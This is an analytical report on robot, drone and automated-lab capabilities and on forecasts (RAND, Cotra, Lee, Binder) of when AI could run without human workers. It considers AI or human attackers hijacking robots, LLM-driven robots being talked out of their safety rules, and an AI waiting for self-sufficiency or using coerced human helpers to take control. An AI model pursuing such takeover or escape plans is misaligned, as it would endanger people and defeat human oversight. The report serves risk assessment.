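The strongest robots are mostly in factories, where a record five million robots were operating in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation also surveys sales of robots that work elsewhere. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), its announcement reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz, reports 2025 sales of almost 250,000 professional robots and 34.2 million consumer ones, mostly for household chores. These figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true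 totals are probably higher.

| Machine | Numbers | What it can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robots | 5 million in use | Repeat a programmed movement | Program, supply and repair them |
| Transport and logistics robots | 117,500 sold in 2025 | Carry goods, mostly indoors | Load them and free them when they get stuck |
| Driverless vehicles | Thousands of mining trucks, about 3,000 Waymo taxis in December 2025 | Drive in areas their makers have prepared for | Charge, clean and repair them, and advise them remotely |
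| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 sold in 2025 | Specialised tasks, mainly in trials | Often steer them remotely |
| Military drones | About 2 million built in Ukraine in 2024 | Fly to a target and explode | Build, arm, launch and usually pilot them |
| Automated laboratories | No reliable count | Measure, mix and test samples | Prepare and load materials, fix faults |

A typical factory robot welds the same joint on one car frame after another. An intruder could make it ruin the car or hit a worker within reach, but could not send it anywhere, because it is fixed to the floor.

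*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, covers robots that sense their surroundings and decide what to do without human control. It excludes most factory robots, which follow a script or a human operator. The review rates 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially. Only two had reached full commercial use: picking varied goods in a warehouse and inspecting things underwater. Two more, food delivery and carrying a person around a building, were in limited trials. Robots could fold basic laundry, tidy a bedroom and sort parcels fairly well in a laboratory or demonstration. The other seven tasks were further from commercial use.

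Robots are much better at moving around than at handling things, which takes more precision. A robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course, but if it reaches for a glass with the same error, it will miss. Warehouse picking works because the owner can arrange the warehouse around the robot. Even there, robots still need people's help. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than a person could, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot.

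Furniture assembly is closer to the work an attacker might want a robot to do, since it involves tools, varied parts and a plan with many steps. In the best demonstration that Rivière and Denain found, the robot positioned one type of plank and a person drove in all the screws.

Even mature robots such as driverless taxis need a lot of human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at dead traffic lights. The requests piled up, and cars blocked the streets. A few weeks later, a DoorDash courier in Atlanta was offered about $11 to drive to a Waymo and shut a door that a passenger had left open.

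### How general-purpose control models work

Until recently, engineers usually wrote or trained a separate program for each robot task. Most leading companies now start with a general model and adapt it. A common type is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Developers start with a model trained on pictures and text, so it can already recognise a mug and identify what a sink is for. They then train it on recordings of robots doing many different jobs, often with people steering them, so that it learns which movements tend to follow from what the cameras show. For a difficult task, they add a few hours of recordings of that task. While the robot is working, the model processes the current camera images, produces a short burst of movement, and repeats the process with new images.

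The start-up Physical Intelligence makes some of the best-known models of this type. Its *π0.7* (2026) introduced one in April that showed "first signs" of recombining skills from different tasks to solve new problems. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, a second, smaller model draws a picture of how the scene should look after the next step, and the main model uses that picture as its goal. The company can also train the main model on failed attempts, as long as they are labeled as failures.

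The hardest public test is the "Humanoid Olympics", a set of chores such as using a key and washing a greasy pan that the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed in a September 2025 blog post. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Three months after the post, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported solutions to top-level tasks in three of the five categories and second-level tasks in the other two.

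| Task | Preparation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Holson's chores, December 2025 | General robot training, plus under 9 hours of recordings for most tasks | 52% on average |
| Holson's chores, same date | The recordings, but no general robot training | 0% |
| Folding T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms, 2026 | No recordings of those arms folding anything | 80% |
| Using an air fryer, 2026 | First attempt at explaining the task | 5% |
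| Using an air fryer, 2026 | After half an hour spent improving the explanation | 95% |

The second row is the strongest evidence that general training works, because a few hours of practice were useless without it. The T-shirt result is also impressive, because skilled human operators steering those arms for the first time did no better than the model.

The air fryer example matters most for AI attackers because the researchers changed only the words of the instruction, which an AI agent could do too. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can* quotes the company's cofounder Sergey Levine as saying that the model can't make toast from a single command, but can if someone talks it through the steps. An agent that got control of such a robot could give those instructions, but it would need good enough vision to see whether each step had worked.

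### Why a high success rate may not be enough

Small failure rates add up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish 20 steps without a mistake only 36 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time. Robots can often try again after a mistake, so dropping laundry matters less than dropping a bottle that might break.

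The robots with the best records do only a narrow range of tasks. One from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a success rate of 99.4 percent, according to Rivière and Denain. But napkins are all alike, and Rivière and Denain found that robots have rarely been shown to handle new objects or places. They advise against assuming that a robot in a video can do so.

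Companies that already use the newer models keep people on call. A customer that packs orders with the previous generation told Physical Intelligence that the latest version had meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". A remote team can help a robot that drops a packet of socks, and might also notice strange behavior if an AI attacker had hijacked the robot.

### Do robots need a sense of touch?

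In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla, two of the best-funded makers, planned to teach robots to use their hands largely from videos of people working. Brooks thinks videos leave out most of what makes people dexterous.

His argument starts from three successes of machine learning, in speech recognition, image labelling and language. In each case, he says, engineers first prepared the raw data in ways that preserved what people need to hear, see or read. They could do this because people had spent a long time learning to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and no robot hand has nearly as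 many.

Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman needed seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and needed about four times as long. He predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had said the problem was a few years from a solution, Scientific American reports. Both men have a stake in the answer, since Nvidia sells chips for robots and Brooks's company makes warehouse robots on wheels.

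Holson's test was a good check on this argument, particularly since he works with Brooks. He had chosen several tasks because he thought they needed a sense of touch or a hand with many fingers. Physical Intelligence did them with cameras and simple pincers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

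So robots can do more without touch than Brooks's essay suggests. His forecast could still be right, because it was about profitable humanoids, and a robot that fails half the time at washing a pan isn't profitable. Perhaps the best evidence against the forecast is that the battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs. According to Rivière and Denain, CATL claims the robots are 99 percent reliable at human speed, but they are doing one task in one factory.

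The match experiment also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. The woman eventually lit the match, but without feeling in her fingertips she took longer and failed several times first. Such delays and failures would be ruinous on an assembly line, but they might not matter to an attacker working in private with plenty of matches. Clumsiness would be a serious problem if the attacker were handling something that could break, spill or explode when dropped.

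### Bodies or control software?

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because of their "brains", which were also the main problem for self-driving cars. In their debate, Lee replies that the robots' bodies are also far behind ours, especially the hands, and that the robots use too much energy and break down too often. The moderator, Clara Collier, suggests that robot hands might make up for a poor sense of touch with sensors that people don't have, as self-driving cars make up for poor vision with laser and radar.

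Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, two researchers at Physical Intelligence, agree with Cotra. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they argue that a lack of intelligence, rather than hardware, has held robots back. They have an interest in this view because their company's main product is that intelligence.

Letting a skilled person steer a robot can help show whether its software or its hardware is limiting it. If the person can do a job that the robot's own software can't, the problem is the software, and if the person fails too, the problem is probably the body or the controls. On the T-shirts, the model and first-time human operators did equally well, so better software might add little until someone has practised with those arms. Better software could not have helped Physical Intelligence's robot turn a shirt sleeve the right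 way out, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside, or peel an orange, which it could not do without a tool.

Whether software or hardware keeps existing robots harmless seems to vary by task, and it affects how much warning people would get. If the limit is software, an update could make thousands of robots much more capable overnight. If it is hardware, an attacker has to wait for somebody to build and sell better robots, which takes years and is hard to miss.

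Hardware limits how long robots can work. Rivière and Denain found that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge, as do long-endurance flying and underwater drones. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. Robots can recharge in a building fitted with charging points, but not when they are on their own in a field.

Repair is harder to automate. Lee contrasts a prototype that breaks after a few days with a human body that works for decades and heals itself. He points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. When he saw them six years earlier, they seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits all played a part.

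Full-size humanoids are also dangerous when they fall. A walking robot puts a lot of energy into its legs to keep its balance, and Brooks calculates that a robot twice as tall needs roughly eight times as much. He advises people to stay at least three metres away. This is an accident risk, however, and people can fairly easily keep that distance from a machine that walks slowly and needs a charge every couple of hours.

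### Drones

Drones can do a lot of harm even though robots are generally clumsy, because flying into something takes no dexterity. In Ukraine, commanders and outside analysts have attributed around 70 percent of battlefield casualties to drones. United Nations monitors counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025.

Drones kill on a large scale because of the large human effort behind them. A small drone carries a small charge and usually kills one person or a few, if it hits anything. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024. Factory workers assembled them, soldiers fitted the explosives and drove them to the front, and crews launched and flew them. People also spent a year and a half preparing Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian air bases.

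Drones are most autonomous in the last part of their flight. A pilot chooses a target on the screen, and software steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Pilots also need less training with it.

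Drones that find and choose human targets on their own seem to be much rarer. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made drones in Libya had been capable of attacking without a link to an operator, but it did not confirm that any had killed someone that way. Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, writes that nearly all autonomous weapons are meant to have a person who can approve or stop a strike. Their designers follow this rule, but an attacker could drop it. A drone that can hit a truck chosen by a person would not need very large technical changes to hit any truck.

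A human attacker gains more from this than an autonomous AI does. He can buy and prepare the drones himself, and with software to fly them, he doesn't need to learn how or find pilots. An AI still needs somebody to obtain, arm and launch each drone. It could try to hijack drones that are already flying, such as those that deliver food in a few American cities, but delivery drones carry no weapons.

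### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory carries out experiments from written instructions. Its machines measure and mix liquids, keep samples at the right temperature, move them between instruments and record the results. Some companies, known as cloud laboratories, sell this service to remote customers.

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had designed, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory had run, more than 36,000 small experiments to lower the cost of making a protein. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures. Staff at such laboratories generally prepare and load materials, clear jams and step in when a result looks wrong.

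A machine that measures liquids precisely replaces some of the practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, but only for the procedures it can perform. The laboratory's owner decides whom to serve and may check a customer's identity and review the proposed work, but there is no widely adopted standard for these checks. By contrast, many companies that make DNA to order belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both their customers and the sequences they order.

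An AI that orders work from a cloud laboratory still relies on the lab's staff, who know what the materials are and can refuse the job.

### One software update from hostile control

The RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns about millions of robots, mostly ones that their owners bought for good reasons. An attacker might find a weakness that many of these robots share and send them all new instructions at once. The attacker would then control robots already working in homes and offices and on roads.

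The possible results are sorted by attacker and severity. Every entry assumes capable robots and AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Threats to leaders and their families | Continuing campaign | Robot insurgency | General warfare |
| Organised group | Threats to opponents | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
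| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | One mass-casualty event | None listed |

RAND gives no probabilities for these possibilities. It writes that an AI pursuing its own goals might also coordinate a large attack, but its table covers only human-directed attacks.

The worst scenario is an attack on a major port with a million people living or working nearby. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones would deliver explosives and block the emergency services. The explosives are what make the plan so deadly, and somebody would first have to get them and load them. The future robots RAND describes might be able to do this, but today's can't, so an attacker would need human helpers.

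Researchers have shown that the first part of RAND's worry, the takeover, is realistic:

- In 2015 two researchers took partial control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.
- In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes and used them to shout abuse at the owners.
- In 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in robot dogs and humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree. It gave full control to someone nearby, and an infected robot could infect others within range.
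- In February 2026 a man who wanted to steer his own DJI vacuum with a games controller found that he could reach about 7,000 other people's as well.

Attackers can also talk some robots that use language models into ignoring their safety rules. In 2024 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did this to three systems, including a robot dog, without breaking into any software. There is no publicly known case of anyone killing a person by hijacking a robot or a car.

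The "millions" of robots that RAND cites differ widely in what they can do. Most of the robots sold each year are small household machines, which can spy on their owners but can hardly hurt them. Factory robots are strong but fixed in place. Humanoids might one day do almost anything, but the federation counted only about 7,000 full-size ones sold in 2025.

Cars are heavy, fast and common, and manufacturers already update them remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and fixed them by sending new software. An attacker who could also send software to those cars could use them to cause physical harm without needing robots with hands.

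### RAND's remedies

Vermeer and colleagues say the most effective approach is to make robots safe from the start and give them only the abilities their job requires. Elder-care robots could have a limited grip and household robots a limited speed, and robots that don't need arms shouldn't have them. They point out that a hacked robot vacuum can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

The next layer is security. Robots might accept updates only when plugged into an authorised charging station, so that nobody could reprogram thousands of them wirelessly. They might also respond to signals that keep them away from sensitive places, and have a safe way to shut down. The layer above that is law, including bans on armed civilian robots and on fully automatic production and delivery of hazardous materials. RAND also suggests keeping human-level AI out of the systems that control mobile robots.

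Some of these proposals conflict. The paper recommends blocking unauthorised wireless signals, but it also recommends giving robots wireless links for human control, shutdown and warnings to keep away. Each link gives defenders a way to stop a hijacked robot, but it is also another target for attackers. Updating only by cable would also slow urgent security fixes unless owners plugged their robots in often.

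The preference for specialised machines goes against the humanoid companies' pitch of one robot for every job. Vermeer and colleagues accept that nearly all, if not all, restrictions on combining abilities would have an economic cost. They want governments to decide early, while designs are still easy to change. On current evidence governments have some time, because a simple specialised robot is usually cheaper and more reliable than a humanoid, which gives buyers a reason to choose it.

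### What an attacker could get from robots today

An AI agent with money can already use some robots as an ordinary customer. It could send a meal by delivery robot or order an experiment from a cloud laboratory, as long as the company accepted the order. People load the machine in both cases, and someone has to take the meal out when it arrives. A driverless taxi could carry a parcel across a city, but it can't pick the parcel up or ring the doorbell.

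An autonomous AI that bought a robot would still need people too. Unitree's smaller humanoid, the G1, costs about $13,500, which is less than the Stockholm café agent's starting budget. But someone has to receive the robot, unpack it, charge it and connect it to the internet. After that it could walk around and do simple tasks badly for a couple of hours at a time. A human attacker could set up the robot himself, but he could do most tasks better with his own hands.

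If the attacker can break into machines that are already running, it could watch people through the machines' cameras, disrupt a warehouse, block a road or cause collisions without any helper. An attacker with full control of a truck like the one used in Nice would not need a willing driver. This is the only robot attack possible in principle today that could approach mass-casualty harm without an intermediary. The attacker would have to defeat the vehicle's security and collision-avoidance systems, and the 2015 Jeep experiment gave the researchers only partial control.

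A person with no special training can go into an unfamiliar building, find what they need, open the packaging and assemble something from the contents. No robot on sale can reliably do all of that, so an AI attacker whose plan has many physical steps would still have to recruit people.

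## When could AI systems run without human labour?

An AI with the goal of outliving humanity has good reason to wait for self-sufficient AI, which could keep running and copying itself after all humans had died. In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters.

A human attacker has no reason to wait until AI systems can run without human labour, and neither does an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. Cotra also doesn't think people are safe until then, since an AI might take control earlier, while still depending on people for essential physical jobs.

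### What the machines would have to do

Just staying switched on would take constant physical work. Cotra imagines swarms of robots looking after the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. To grow, the AIs would also have to:

- mine very pure quartz and turn it into silicon wafers;
- etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuits using light;
- put up new data centres and power stations;
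- build and repair the robots that do all this;
- find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, and cope with pollution, heat and solar storms.

AIs could put off some of this. Cotra points out that they could at first fit more copies onto the same chips by condensing themselves into smaller models. An AI with a warehouse full of spare parts might attack before it was self-sufficient and try to automate the remaining jobs before the spares ran out. That would be very risky, because if robots couldn't do even one of those jobs, everything might eventually shut down.

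The AIs would also need the robots to be in place already. If utilities still sent people to repair power lines, an AI that knew how to do the job might not have enough robots to take over when those people died. Cotra considers this a strength of her definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as machines can do it.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing the people from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero. A combine harvester, for example, greatly increases what a farmer can do, but it does nothing without one. She calls machines "adequate" in a sector once they can produce something without people, however slowly. She expects machines to become adequate in AI research within a couple of years. Chip, power and robot production would follow later, after AI researchers had built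 systems that learn physical skills from much less data.

### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts when they debated the question in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and could easily come sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

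Part of the disagreement comes from what each side treats as normal. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a rough rule that each side uses. People who expect slow change note that the richest economies have grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, television and computers. People who expect fast change look back to 3000 BC, when growth was perhaps 0.1 percent a year. Growth then sped up because more people had more ideas, which produced more food and so more people. A similar loop might start again if AIs and robots could make more AIs and robots.

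Lee is cautious because he has reported on delivery robots and driverless cars, which spread much more slowly than he once expected. Cotra favours the fast view and expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote job in the early 2030s. She thinks such AIs could then use human labour to build robots, and might be running their own supply chain within a year or two.

People would probably do that building work as ordinary paid jobs. If the AIs later turned on them, a huge number of workers would have been unwitting intermediaries who had nothing suspicious to report.

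### Hands, repairs and know-how

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether poor software or poor bodies hold humanoid robots back. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) gives some historical evidence for Cotra's view that software matters more. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Crude hands can evidently do skilled work when a skilled person controls them. Lee partly agrees, and thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, though people might have to fit bigger knobs to the machines the robots use.

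Repair seems a harder problem. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out. Manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably as output grows, but improvements in reliability are harder to predict. He says Waymo's software already handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99 percent would take.

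Without people, machines could keep running only if robots lasted long enough to build their own replacements. Suppose that making one robot takes 500 hours of robot labour, from mining the metal to final assembly. A robot that works for 5,000 hours before it wears out could in principle build ten more, but one that lasts 400 hours couldn't build even one, and the robot population would shrink to nothing however capable its software was. In practice, robots would have to last much longer than 500 hours, because they would also spend much of their time working on power lines and in chip factories.

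Lee also worries about tacit knowledge. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs on much of this knowledge, because automating those jobs is profitable. She also expects future AIs to learn quickly enough to work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

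Lee was not sure that automation would be so profitable. A chip factory that replaced its staff would save their wages but might not run much faster. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, since TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI companies' chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Her case is weaker for the thousands of more ordinary parts and materials that chip factories and power stations depend on. The moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that there may be less incentive to automate their production. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many such jobs at once, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time.

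Lee expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time, because this is usually cheapest. A simple robot fixed to the factory floor can do 90 percent of a task, and a person can put the box of parts next to it. Companies would then automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire somebody for the rest, and expand.

Binder thinks the few tasks that still needed people would do little to slow an automated economy. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But that much larger economy would still stop if those workers died. Binder could therefore be right that output will grow very rapidly even if Lee is right that people will remain indispensable. Binder replies that somebody will probably have automated the last tasks by then.

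Cotra also thinks AIs might skip humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in biology laboratories until they had developed tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. He says engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in some respects, but are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. A finger that heals after a cut may be just as far off. This is the hardest of their disagreements to settle, because the robot industry's figures wouldn't show that such a machine was coming.

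### How many people would have to stay?

An AI that needed only a few human helpers might be nearly as dangerous as one that needed none. Cotra therefore asks how many people it takes to keep AI systems running, and guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. She thinks the danger changes once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could then be enough to keep the systems running.

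Nobody could secretly recruit tens of millions of people, but organisations with thousands of members, such as Aum Shinrikyo, have kept terrible secrets. Aum Shinrikyo's members could not have run a power grid, but Cotra thinks an AI's future helpers might not need expertise, because they could wear cameras and earpieces and the AI would tell them what to do.

Lee agrees that an AI could run a society in this way at least a decade before robots could replace everyone, if people were willing. He doubts that thousands of people would be enough, even with millions of robots doing most of the work. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and be at the mine in Chile if a vital mineral comes from there. He won't commit to a number, but thinks it might be in the millions or far higher.

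Lee's argument is strong for today's economy, but an AI that prepared for years could stockpile minerals, choose simpler designs and abandon every industry that serves only human customers. Any remaining human workers would need food and medical care, and unless robots provided these, more people would have to survive than the AI itself employed. But survivors of a collapse might work for whoever still had food and electricity, which would make them much easier to recruit than people are today.

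### The arithmetic of robot numbers

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Cotra asked whether, once production was doubling every year, it would be right to extrapolate that trend.

If yearly output grows by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to rise from *A* to *B* is

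log(*B*/*A*) / log(*g*).

The starting figure Cotra mentioned, about 10,000 humanoids a year, is now out of date. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports the latest count by the market research firm Counterpoint, which found that more than 16,000 were shipped in the third quarter and 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. The table uses 50,000.

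| Yearly growth in output | Time from 10,000 to 100 million a year | Time from 50,000 to 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 17 years | 14 years (about 2040) |
| Doubles | 13 years | 11 years (about 2037) |
| Triples | 8 years | 7 years (about 2033) |

Starting with five times as many robots saves only one to three years, so the growth rate matters far more than the starting figure. Output roughly tripled in 2026, from about 16,000 robots the year before. The slowest row uses the forecast in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), in which output rises from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030.

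Even the counts of robots already sold differ widely. For the first half of 2026, TechNode gives a world total of 19,100 and Counterpoint gives 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites the highest figure, from another Chinese industry report. Using that figure would make the dates in the table only about a year earlier.

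The number of robots needed is more debatable. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions, not Lee's 100 million. If annual output starts at 50,000 robots and doubles every year, it passes 5 million in less than seven years.

Lee's figure also refers to robots in use, while the table shows annual production. With output doubling each year, the number in use would reach 100 million about a year earlier than the table suggests if robots never wore out. But if each robot lasted a week, factories making 100 million a year would keep only about 2 million working at any time. Lee pays so much attention to elbow motors because the number of working robots depends on how long each one lasts.

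Some forecasters have been far too cautious. Omdia (2024), another market research firm, expected yearly humanoid shipments to pass 10,000 by 2027 and reach 38,000 in 2030. The industry shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Omdia now thinks more than a million a year is possible by the early 2030s. Lee's rule that physical things always take longer than people think has not held so far for humanoid output, though Lee never disputed that companies could build many robots that are not very useful.

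### What buyers use them for

Buyers don't yet use most humanoids for the kind of work that keeps an AI running. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in that half-year were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 19 percent were for jobs like greeting and guiding customers. Only 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

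TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses make up over 70 percent of shipments, which looks more encouraging. The two sources may not conflict, since a company that rents out dancing robots could count as a commercial user.

A robot that only collects data still helps Cotra's case, because its recordings can train better software for later models. But robots that only dance would not keep a power station running, however many there were. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that logistics, manufacturing and car making would account for 72 percent of the humanoids installed in 2027. That prediction should soon provide a good test of whether humanoids are becoming more useful, since the three industries' share would have to quadruple in little more than a year.

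AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. It told Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that building a prototype, manufacturing it in bulk and maintaining it for years are "entirely separate challenges", even though it has good reason to play down the difficulty. Lee makes much the same point. Shipments measure success at bulk manufacturing but provide almost no evidence about maintenance.

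### If robots suddenly became useful

Sales forecasts, such as IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), assume that the market will grow fairly gradually. Other writers ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) considers factories and parts, while Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) looks mainly at costs and the car industry's capacity.

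| Forecast | What it assumes | Yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Sales grow by nearly 95 percent a year | Over 510,000 humanoids in 2030 |
| Denain and Rivière | A huge surge in demand at the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids "clearly achievable", 5 to 10 million plausible |
| Binder | AI can do all human mental work | Tens of millions of robots of all kinds within a few years |
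| Todd | Robots can do manual jobs, and car makers convert their factories | Possibly 1 billion humanoids within five years |

Todd's figure looks far too high. Output would have to grow more than sevenfold every year to get from 50,000 to a billion in five years. The fastest growth in Denain and Rivière's historical comparisons was less than fivefold a year, for American synthetic rubber in the Second World War, and that industry took four years to build.

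Denain and Rivière are more persuasive because they identify what would run out. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The shortage would be worse if Lee is right that robots need much better hands. The current version of Tesla's robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and similar designs could triple the number of reducers per robot.

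The scale-up would depend heavily on people at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories, not counting those who make the parts. They deliberately leave out superintelligent management and robots that help build other robots, either of which could speed up growth.

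Binder does consider robots building robots. He uses American government tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. He estimates that an economy without human workers could double its machines, factories and robots in about a year if it reinvested everything it produced, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have no workers.

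*The Industrial Explosion* also estimates that automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Before that stage, it forecasts that AI-directed human workers will raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If so, the economy would grow very fast while AI still depended on human workers.

Both estimates start from AI that can already do all mental work, and Binder also assumes that it can operate robots. They suggest that robots would multiply quickly after that point, but they don't cover when AI will reach it. A machine economy that doubles every year is therefore compatible with Lee's fifty years if the last few human tasks are hard enough to automate.

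### Would institutions slow it down?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but argue that the pace will depend more on people and organisations than on the technology's abilities. An earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that adoption lags decades behind invention where mistakes can be dangerous. Mistakes on a power grid can be dangerous, so a grid operator may keep its repair crews for many years after a robot first mends a line in a demonstration.

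Cotra doubts that rules and habits would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since it is lightly regulated and open to new technology, and AI companies could buy suppliers that refuse to automate. Binder thinks a few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He adds that if one country banned the robots, another would welcome them and grow rich.

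Binder's reply is good evidence that somebody would build many robots, but self-sufficiency is harder because it depends on the slowest part of the supply chain. An AI with fully automated data centres would still not be self-sufficient if the nearest power station needed a human crew. Institutions could therefore delay self-sufficiency for much longer than they could delay the robot boom. Institutions would offer less protection if an AI had already gained control of a country and could order its power companies to automate.

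### What would change their minds?

Both debaters want to see how many humanoids companies make and how capable the robots are. Lee pays particular attention to cost and ease of repair. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong and that self-sufficient AI could come relatively soon. The tripling of output in 2026 is at least the start of such a rise, though Lee could still reasonably wait to see whether buyers want the robots for work.

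Cotra wants to see a graph of how robot hands improve over time and to know whether $100 million could buy a really good one. It would count more against her forecast if nobody could make such a hand at any price than if making one were merely unprofitable. She would also expect self-sufficiency to take longer if general-purpose robot software stopped improving over the next couple of years. The software has kept improving so far, judging by the household chores that Physical Intelligence's robots learned in 2025 and the new skills they showed in 2026.

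Cotra and Lee would disagree about what it meant if specialised robots spread quickly through mines, chip factories and power stations but companies built few humanoids. Cotra would count this as progress towards self-sufficiency, because machines would be doing more of the work. Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential, because he thinks only something like a humanoid can do all the odd jobs that specialised machines leave over.

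To settle this, Cotra proposes mapping the whole AI supply chain, recording what people and machines do at each stage, and tracking how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Power companies and chip makers could answer part of the question now by working out how long each plant would keep running if no staff came to work.
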